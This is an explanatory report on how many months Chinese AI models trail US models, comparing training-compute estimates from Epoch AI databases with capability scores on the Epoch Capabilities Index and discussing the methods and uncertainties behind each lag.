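# How far Chinese AI models trail US models in training compute and in capability

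## What it means to be months behind

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from companies in the United States and China. US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have led, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have followed. Analysts usually express the gap as the number of months between US models reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. That number depends heavily on what they compare. Leading Chinese models trail by roughly two years or more in the amount of computation used for training, but by roughly four to eight months in capability on most broad measures.

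Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, then its largest language model, on 24 September 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By these estimates, a US company had passed Qwen3-Max's level of training compute at least 30 months before Alibaba reached it.

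Qwen3-Max matches a much later US model in capability than in training compute. It scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale, in data running to December 2025. The first US model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, about five months before Qwen3-Max came out. GPT-4 scored about 126, almost 20 points lower than Qwen3-Max, even though Alibaba seems to have used less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

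### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here cover only the final training run. Many developers do not publish their training compute. *Estimation*, a section of Epoch AI's database documentation, describes two main ways to estimate it.

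One way is to count operations. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, only the active parameters count.

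The other way is to estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve. This share, called utilisation, is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. Epoch's worked example is an OpenAI image model whose training took the equivalent of one Nvidia chip running for about 2,500 days. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation.

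The weak point in the Qwen3-Max estimate is the number of active parameters. Alibaba announced a trillion total parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. At that token count, Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 70 billion active parameters. Other Alibaba models suggest how far off this might be. The mid-sized Qwen3-235B activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, a little over 9%. The same share in Qwen3-Max would give 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4. A much later flagship activates 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). That share in Qwen3-Max would give about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

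Epoch AI's own margin is far wider. It labels each estimate to show the 90% interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Qwen3-Max is "Speculative", so its interval runs from about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, not far above GPT-3 of 2020, to almost 5 × 10²⁶, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. Taken alone, the label would allow a compute lag of anything from a few months to about five years. The published sizes narrow this range considerably, because the formula would give only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP even if all trillion parameters were active.

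The GPT-4 figure is uncertain too. Epoch marks it "Likely" in its table, but its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate because the figure relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. If OpenAI used less than 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the first US model to reach that level would be a later one, and the gap would be shorter than 30 months.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released five days after Qwen3-Max, is better documented and supports the same point with less guesswork. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and labels the estimate "Confident". Even the top of the interval for that label, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is only around half the central estimate for GPT-4. The model's ECI is about 145. The pattern continued after 2025. An August 2026 table from Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.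 Both models have lower compute estimates than Qwen3-Max but score higher.

### Benchmarks and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The gap between two models can vary widely from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* page lists a score of 73% for that model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where o3 scores 82%. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of facts, both models score 49%. A combined index such as the ECI is meant to average out such differences.

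The frontier is the highest training compute or measured capability that any released model has reached. Different models can lead on the two measures at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used far more training compute than any earlier Chinese model, and more than Grok 3, which Epoch lists as the first model past 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet when xAI released Grok 4, it scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than o3, which was three months old.

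Scores on the index also move after release. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift the score of an old model. Qwen3-Max has slipped since the first comparison:

| Epoch data | Qwen3-Max's ECI | Interval | First US model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 5 months |
| 1 September 2026 | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March 2025) | 6 months |
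| November 2026 | 142 | not given | Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March 2025) | 6 months |

The original five-month lag has therefore become about six months, and a slightly different rule would make it nine. In the November figures on Epoch AI's *o3* page, OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 scores 141, one point below Qwen3-Max. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal when it compares the two countries. The lag would start at o1 if it were measured from the first US model to match Qwen3-Max rather than the first to surpass it.

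The uncertainty intervals matter more than the slippage. In the September data, the top of Qwen3-Max's interval is 157.8, and no US model released by September 2025 scored much above 150. On that evidence alone, Qwen3-Max might not have been behind at all. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is again firmer, with Epoch AI putting its score between 142.5 and 146.8. The US frontier passed the bottom of that range with o1 and the top with o3, so the lag is between five and nine months, leaving aside the uncertainty in the US scores.

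### From a ratio to months

This report has so far described two kinds of gap. A vertical gap is the difference between two models at one moment, expressed as a ratio of compute or a difference in score. For example, Grok 4's estimated compute is 33 times that of Qwen3-Max. A horizontal gap is the time, measured in months, between two developers reaching the same level of compute or the same score.

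News reports often give the gap as a difference in scores rather than in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%. That may be a lag of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast the leading score is rising.

For compute the conversion is short. Suppose the frontier grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *g*ᵗ. To find how long it takes to grow by a ratio *r*, set *g*ᵗ = *r* and solve for *t*:

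months = 12 × ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In an analysis of data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading language models developed outside China was growing 4.8-fold a year. With *r* = 33 and *g* = 4.8, the formula gives 27 months. Counting back 27 months from the release of Grok 4 leads to April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, so the trend and the release dates agree well in this case, though they need not in general. If compute had only doubled each year, the same 33-fold ratio would have meant a lag of five years.

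Taking the logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in the compute estimates. If compute grows 4.8-fold a year, an error of a factor of 3 in the ratio changes the lag by 8 months, a factor of 10 by 18 months, and a factor of 31 by 26 months. The error in a compute lag based on one "Speculative" estimate can therefore be about as large as the lag itself.

Converting an ECI gap into months needs no logarithm, because the frontier has advanced by a roughly constant number of points a year. The lag in months is the gap in points divided by the yearly gain, times 12. However, the yearly gain has changed. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year. A five-point gap therefore equaled ten months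 at the old pace and equals about four at the new one, so a country that stayed five points behind throughout could appear to be catching up.

Even when measured over the right period, an average pace gives only a rough estimate of how many months a gap in points represents. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. At an average pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months.

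### Looking back and looking forward

"Months behind" can also refer either to how long ago the leader had the follower's current score (the backward-looking lag) or to how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score (the forward-looking lag). For example, a leader might score 120 today and gain one point a month, while a follower scores 114 and gains half a point a month. The leader scored 114 six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The follower will need twelve months to reach 120, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months, and by then the leader will be at 132. If the follower instead gained two points a month, the forward-looking lag would be three months and the backward-looking lag would still be six. The two lags are equal only if the follower takes as long to go from 114 to 120 as the leader did.

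The backward-looking lag uses the leader's growth rate for *g* in the formula, and the forward-looking lag uses the follower's. Epoch's January 2025 analysis found that the training compute of Chinese models was growing 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, going from Qwen3-Max's compute to Grok 4's would take 40 months, compared with 27 at the leader's rate. The widely quoted lag of two years, from the same analysis, is also forward-looking. It is the time China's trend would need to reach the level of the non-Chinese trend in January 2025. Growth of 2.9-fold a year amounts to a factor of 8.4 over two years, which the non-Chinese trend had covered in about 16 months.

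The two capability lags differ for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was announced on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for it. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March 2026, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch later gave Kimi K3 a higher score, 157.3, but this was still between the scores of the same two models.

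For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic launched the model for selected organisations on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, so scaling01 puts the lag at 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14. Counting from the announcement of Kimi K3 better shows how much longer Chinese developers will need to reach that score, and gives just under eight months. All of these are forecasts, and they assume that Chinese developers keep to their recent pace.

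Governments, researchers and investors use such figures. Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index, the UK government and policy institutions among those that cite its work. Bank of America analysts, in a note reported by Tom's Hardware, took Kimi K3 as a sign that Chinese flagship models can make large gains despite constraints on compute. An investor comparing products now on sale can use a backward-looking lag, but an official who wants to know how soon a Chinese developer will have an ability that a US company has just demonstrated needs the forward-looking one.

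## Dating the compute lag from model databases

The two-year compute lag comes from trend lines that Epoch AI fitted to a 7 January 2025 snapshot of its model database. A more direct method is to look up in the database when a US developer first trained a model with as much compute as a given Chinese one. The two methods roughly agree for January 2025. For the largest Chinese models of 2026, the direct method gives a lag of about 2.5 to 3.5 years.

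### Fitting the two trends

Epoch AI first sorted the models in its database into two groups. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters in the People's Republic of China, including any joint projects with foreign companies. The second group contains all other models, including some from Europe and the Middle East, but US companies trained most of the largest models in it.

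The snapshot held 2,361 models. Dropping those without a publication date or a compute figure left 2,233, of which 485 were Chinese. Epoch also removed models that developers had fine-tuned separately from an existing model, to avoid counting the same training twice. It excluded two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as outliers.

Most of the remaining models were small, and Epoch wanted to know how fast the largest were growing. It therefore kept the "rolling top 10" in each group, meaning the models that ranked among their group's ten largest by training compute when they came out. It then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. The order of these steps matters because ranking all kinds of model together first removed most language models from before 2020, when they were much smaller than the largest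 AI systems of other kinds and still catching up.

Epoch also tried keeping only the largest model at each date, but this stricter rule leaves very few data points. With it, compute grew 3.1-fold a year in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere, compared with 2.9-fold and 4.8-fold for the top 10.

Growth by a constant factor each year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch fitted lines of this kind:

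log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × year

If the slope is b, compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year, so a slope of 0.46 means 2.9-fold annual growth and a slope of 0.68 means 4.8-fold. Because the growth rate may have changed over time, Epoch also tried fits with a breakpoint, a month in which the slope changes. The two segments either met at the breakpoint or had an upward jump between them, and each had to cover at least ten models.

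A fit with more parameters can always follow the data more closely, even if the extra detail is only noise. To allow for this, Epoch compared the fits by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of models, and *L* the probability of the data under the fit. A lower BIC is better. With 49 models, each extra parameter adds ln(49), or 3.9, to the BIC, so it has to improve the fit term by more than that to lower the total. When two fits' BIC values were less than 2 apart, Epoch chose the one that better predicted models left out of the fitting. If their prediction errors were also within 5% of each other, it chose the one with fewer parameters.

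For the non-Chinese models, this procedure selected a single line with growth of 4.8-fold a year. For the Chinese models, it selected a line whose slope changed in October 2021, with growth of 2.9-fold a year after that, which gives the forward-looking lag of two years.

The Chinese result depended on the rule for choosing between fits with close BIC values. The fit with the lowest BIC had an upward jump in April 2021, followed by growth of 3.5-fold a year, which would cut the lag to about 1.5 years. The lowest-BIC fit for the non-Chinese models also differed from the one chosen, with a breakpoint in December 2019 and growth of 4.3-fold a year afterwards.

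This choice makes little difference to the backward-looking lag, which is about 16 months with the fits that Epoch selected and about 15 months with the lowest-BIC fits. It has more effect on how the lag changes over time. If Chinese compute grows 2.9-fold a year and the other group's grows 4.8-fold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.66 each year. Chinese compute takes almost six months to grow by that factor, so the forward-looking lag lengthens by almost six months a year. With growth of 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold, it lengthens by only two months a year.

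Epoch estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeated the whole procedure, including the search for breakpoints, on 1,000 random samples of the data, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. The spread of the results gives a 90% interval. This interval reflects how much the trend depends on which models are in the data, but it doesn't account for errors common to all the samples, such as a tendency to overestimate the compute of US models.

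### Finding when a US model first passed the same compute

The direct method needs only a list of the largest known training runs and their dates. The first table shows the US models that set a record for training compute, along with GPT-5, which did not. The estimates come from two Epoch AI lists, one from mid-2025 and one from December 2025. The mid-2025 list uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", and the December list uses the labels described above, from "Confident" to "Speculative".

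| US model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 (announced) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | No |

The second table gives the lag for nine Chinese models, counted from the first US model with a higher compute estimate. The figures for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 are calculated from the models' sizes, and the Kimi K3 figure also relies on a guess about its training data.

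| Chinese model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | First US model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | GPT-4 | 10 months |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | May 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 months |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | GPT-4 | 21 months |
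| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | GPT-4 | 25 months |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Own calculation | GPT-4 | 28 months |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | August 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | GPT-4 | 29 months |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | GPT-4 | 30 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 1.0–2.3 × 10²⁵ | Own calculation | GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 31–40 months |

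The three models from January to August 2024 each set a Chinese record for training compute and trailed the US by less than a year. The later models trailed by much more, but none of them set a record. The clearest example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a seventh of the compute of Doubao-pro, a model ByteDance had launched seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V3's 21-month lag therefore shows how far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI in compute, but other Chinese companies were closer.

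The same applies to the 30-month lag of Qwen3-Max, because ByteDance had reached that level of compute by 2024. If the compute lag means the time until any Chinese developer reached a given level, Qwen3-Max is the wrong model to measure it with.

However, no later Chinese model in the table has a higher central estimate than Doubao-pro. The US passed that level with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, so by December 2026 the highest known Chinese level was three years behind. Treating GLM-4-Plus as the Chinese record instead gives the same result, because its estimate also lies between those for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

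For January 2025, the date of Epoch's snapshot, the same calculation gives a lag of 13 months, close to the 16 months from the trend lines. If both trends had continued, the backward-looking lag would have grown to about two years by December 2026, a year less than the direct method gives. Chinese developers therefore seem either to have scaled up more slowly since 2024 than the earlier trend suggested or to have trained larger models without revealing their size.

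US export controls kept Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese company Moonshot, said in early 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute."

Some of the individual lags are sensitive to small errors in the estimates, because the US record rises in large steps. The estimate for Doubao-pro is only 20% higher than the one for GPT-4. If GPT-4 took slightly more compute than Doubao-pro, the US passed that level in March 2023 and the lag was 14 months instead of five. The "Likely" label on GPT-4 allows for an error of a factor of ten, so a 20% difference is far too small to show which model took more compute. The release date is also uncertain, because ByteDance kept updating Doubao-pro during 2024. If the estimate describes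 a version from the end of the year, the lag behind Gemini 1.0 Ultra was about a year.

The lag estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are more reliable. The largest well-documented US model before GPT-4 was Google's PaLM of April 2022. With 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4 then raised the US record more than eightfold, so the lag of any Chinese model between the two is measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3's training compute could be six times as high without changing its lag. If it were 30% lower, though, the lag would be measured from PaLM's release and would be 11 months longer.

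### Kimi K3 and other models from 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, more than any earlier open-weight model, but only those active for each token count towards its training compute. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), described a design in which 16 of 896 "experts" process each token, but did not give the number of active parameters.

Outside analysts had to guess Kimi K3's active parameter count. A calculation in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, on the forum LessWrong, assumed 65 billion. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), later gave the number as 104 billion, which is 60% more. Tim Rots's reimplementation, *Kimi K3* (2026), supports the higher figure. Rots rebuilt the published architecture and counted 104.1 billion active parameters, close to the technical report's more exact figure of 104.2 billion.

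An error of that size in the parameter count can lead to a larger error in the compute estimate. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, and according to the LessWrong calculation, developers who use compute as efficiently as possible increase both together. Compute then rises with the square of the active parameters, so a model with 60% more active parameters would take about 2.6 times as much compute.

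The number of training tokens is still missing from this calculation. Neither the launch announcement nor the abstract of the technical report gives one, and Epoch AI does not seem to have published an estimate of Kimi K3's training compute. The figures below are therefore this report's own calculation. They use the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens, with token counts from earlier Chinese models:

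| Assumed training tokens | Where the number comes from | Training compute (FLOP) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 36 trillion | Qwen3-Max | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 31 months |

The lowest token count comes from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to produce Kimi K2.5. The middle row is probably the best guess, since a developer is unlikely to use less data for a larger model. That row puts Kimi K3 slightly below GPT-4 in training compute.

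The result is close enough to GPT-4's estimate that the lag could easily be nine months shorter. Kimi K3 would pass that estimate if it were trained on 34 trillion tokens, and other Chinese developers use about that many. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so Epoch AI's estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to 33 trillion training tokens.

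Comparing Kimi K3 with the trend avoids this jump. In the middle row, Grok 4 used 26 times as much compute as Kimi K3. At growth of 4.8-fold a year, the US trend reached Kimi K3's level in about June 2023, 25 months before Grok 4 came out. The lag is therefore 37 months. It is 42 months with the lowest token count and 36 months with the highest.

The formula covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Moonshot used reinforcement learning heavily for Kimi K3. Even if reinforcement learning doubled the total in the middle row to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Kimi K3 would still be below Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the lag would be 31 months.

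In the middle row, Moonshot's training compute grew 6.4-fold in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, well above the 2.9-fold trend. But Kimi K2 used about an eighth of the compute of Doubao-pro, so most of this growth brought Moonshot closer to the level ByteDance had reached two years earlier.

Other Chinese models from 2026 fall in the same range or below it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-Max, the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-4. The estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 are well below GPT-4's. Both models came out in 2026, so they trail GPT-4 by at least 33 months.

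### Undisclosed US training runs

Compute estimates are generally more precise for Chinese models than for US ones. Chinese companies often publish the size of their models and the amount of training data, while most leading US companies publish neither. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list identifies 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Three of the four Chinese models on the list have high-precision estimates. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has one, and eight of those models have no numerical estimate. Epoch included these eight based on their performance and their developers' computing resources.

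Some of the other US figures rest on passing remarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch cites this in support of its estimate. From Anthropic's comments about the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch estimated a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also revises its figures, and lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the mid-2025 list to 3.5 × 10²⁶ in the December table.

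One way to test how much this matters is to ignore all the US models with uncertain estimates. The mid-2025 list contains three US models released by July 2024 with high-precision estimates:

- Inflection AI's Inflection-2, from November 2023, at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If these had been the only US models, China would have been ahead for part of 2024. GLM-4 came out five months before Nemotron-4 340B, the first of the three to use more compute than GLM-4, and Doubao-pro came out two months before Llama 3.1-405B. The 2024 lags in the table therefore depend entirely on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

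Kimi K3's lag is less sensitive and would still be 24 months, because Meta released Llama 3.1-405B two years earlier and trained it with more compute than even the highest estimate for Kimi K3. Moonshot would have needed to train Kimi K3 on about 61 trillion tokens to match that compute. Qwen3-Max's lag would fall from 30 months to 15.

These lags are lower bounds, because an undisclosed US model could only mean that the US passed a given compute level earlier. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is roughly right, the longer lags in the table are the better estimates.

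Secrecy is a bigger problem for the forward-looking lag, which requires knowing how much compute the US leaders use now. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. US companies have therefore probably trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing the details. At the Chinese trend of 2.9-fold growth a year, it would take about three years to get from Kimi K3's estimated compute to Grok 4's. If the US frontier grew by another factor of 4.8 between July 2025 and July 2026, it would take four and a half years to reach the July 2026 level.

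### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from a model's benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. It collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log *C*))

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *C* is the training compute. Solving for compute gives

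log *C* = (ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) − *a*) / *b*

Epoch does this for every available benchmark and takes the median.

The estimates are least reliable for models that answer nearly every question correctly. An increase in score from 95% to 97% corresponds to as much extra compute as an increase from 50% to 63%, so a few unclear or mislabelled questions can change the estimate considerably.

Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute one at a time and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. All three of the named Chinese models in the test came out too high:

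| Chinese model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6-fold |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1-fold |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9-fold |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but an efficient developer would produce this kind of error. If a company's models achieve high scores with little compute, the curve overestimates how much they used.

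That casts doubt on the highest Chinese estimate in the record-crossing table, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, which Epoch groups with the models whose compute it estimated from benchmark scores. If this estimate is too high by a factor of 1.9, as it was for Qwen2.5 72B, GLM-4-Plus used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Doubao-pro.

Imputation also makes the compute lag partly dependent on the capability lag, because a US model's imputed compute is estimated from its benchmark scores. If US developers became more efficient and their models scored higher with the same compute, the imputed estimates would rise anyway and overstate the US lead in compute. Overestimating compute by a factor of two across the whole non-Chinese trend would add eight months to the forward-looking lag. Epoch's documentation warns against using imputed values to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, and comparing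 the two lags does this.

Imputed compute values have little effect on the two-year figure. Epoch AI imputed the compute of 11 models for its January 2025 analysis, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at most 11 of the 109 models behind the trend lines had imputed values. Adding them did not noticeably change the results.

Individual crossing dates are more vulnerable to errors in the compute estimates. The estimate for GPT-4 comes from reports about hardware and training time, so lags counted from GPT-4 do not depend on benchmark scores unless the Chinese estimate does. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines hardware information with imputation. The three-year age of the Chinese record depends on that estimate, but the age would be greater if the US had already passed Doubao-pro's level with GPT-4.

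Epoch does not impute training compute for reasoning models such as o1, because they also gain from extra computation while answering. It also did not impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models used to fit the curves. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so the method would have overestimated the model's training compute.

### Chinese models missing from the databases

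A Chinese model missing from the data can make the lag look longer than it is. One reason for gaps is that Epoch's best-known dataset covers only "notable" models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to develop. A Chinese model that came second to a US one and had few citations might not qualify even if it was among the largest in China.

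For this reason, the January 2025 analysis used the full database instead. The notable dataset had just over 800 entries in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, while the full snapshot from January 2025 had 2,361. Counting only notable models would probably have put China further behind.

The full database also has gaps. Epoch AI finds new models with a weekly automated Google search, and its staff add others by hand. It says its team has more difficulty finding models through Chinese-language documents and websites, but believes it misses few frontier models.

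The search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP was also uneven. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, but ByteDance was the only Chinese company among them. For other Chinese developers, Epoch looked for models with high scores on two China-focused leaderboards, which would miss a model that was trained with a lot of compute but performed poorly. Epoch also lists 22 models, from all countries, that it believes used less than 10²⁵ FLOP but cannot confidently rule out.

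A Chinese model missing from the databases would shorten the lag only if it used more training compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which set the US record of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If such a model had used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would hold the Chinese record but leave the lag unchanged, because the US first passed that level with Gemini. The next US record was Grok 3 in February 2025, so a Chinese model just above Gemini's level would reduce the lag in December 2026 from three years to 22 months.

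## Computing power that the final training run does not count

The compute lags given so far cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers use computing power to test ideas at smaller scale, generate training data and train models they never release. This other work takes up most of their research and development (R&D) compute, so the gap in resources between US and Chinese companies may be larger or smaller than a comparison of final runs suggests.

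### The final run's share of R&D spending

Epoch AI first made this comparison for OpenAI, using figures from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion.

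Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, at roughly $400 million. That figure uses middle values from Epoch's estimated ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. All the final runs together cost a little under $500 million, or about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

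Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of the models each company released. Developers pay for a model's computation months before its release, so they compared each period's spending with models released in a period that began one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025.

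They converted training compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and the same price range as for OpenAI. For example, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 took an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 25% utilisation, that would take 4.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at $2.25 an hour.

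| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final-run spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, but only 15 times as much on final runs. It spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute and 18 times as much on final runs. Comparing only final runs therefore understates OpenAI's lead in spending by a factor of 2.4 over MiniMax and 1.3 over Z.ai. If compute grows 4.8-fold a year, those factors are equal to about seven months and two months of growth.

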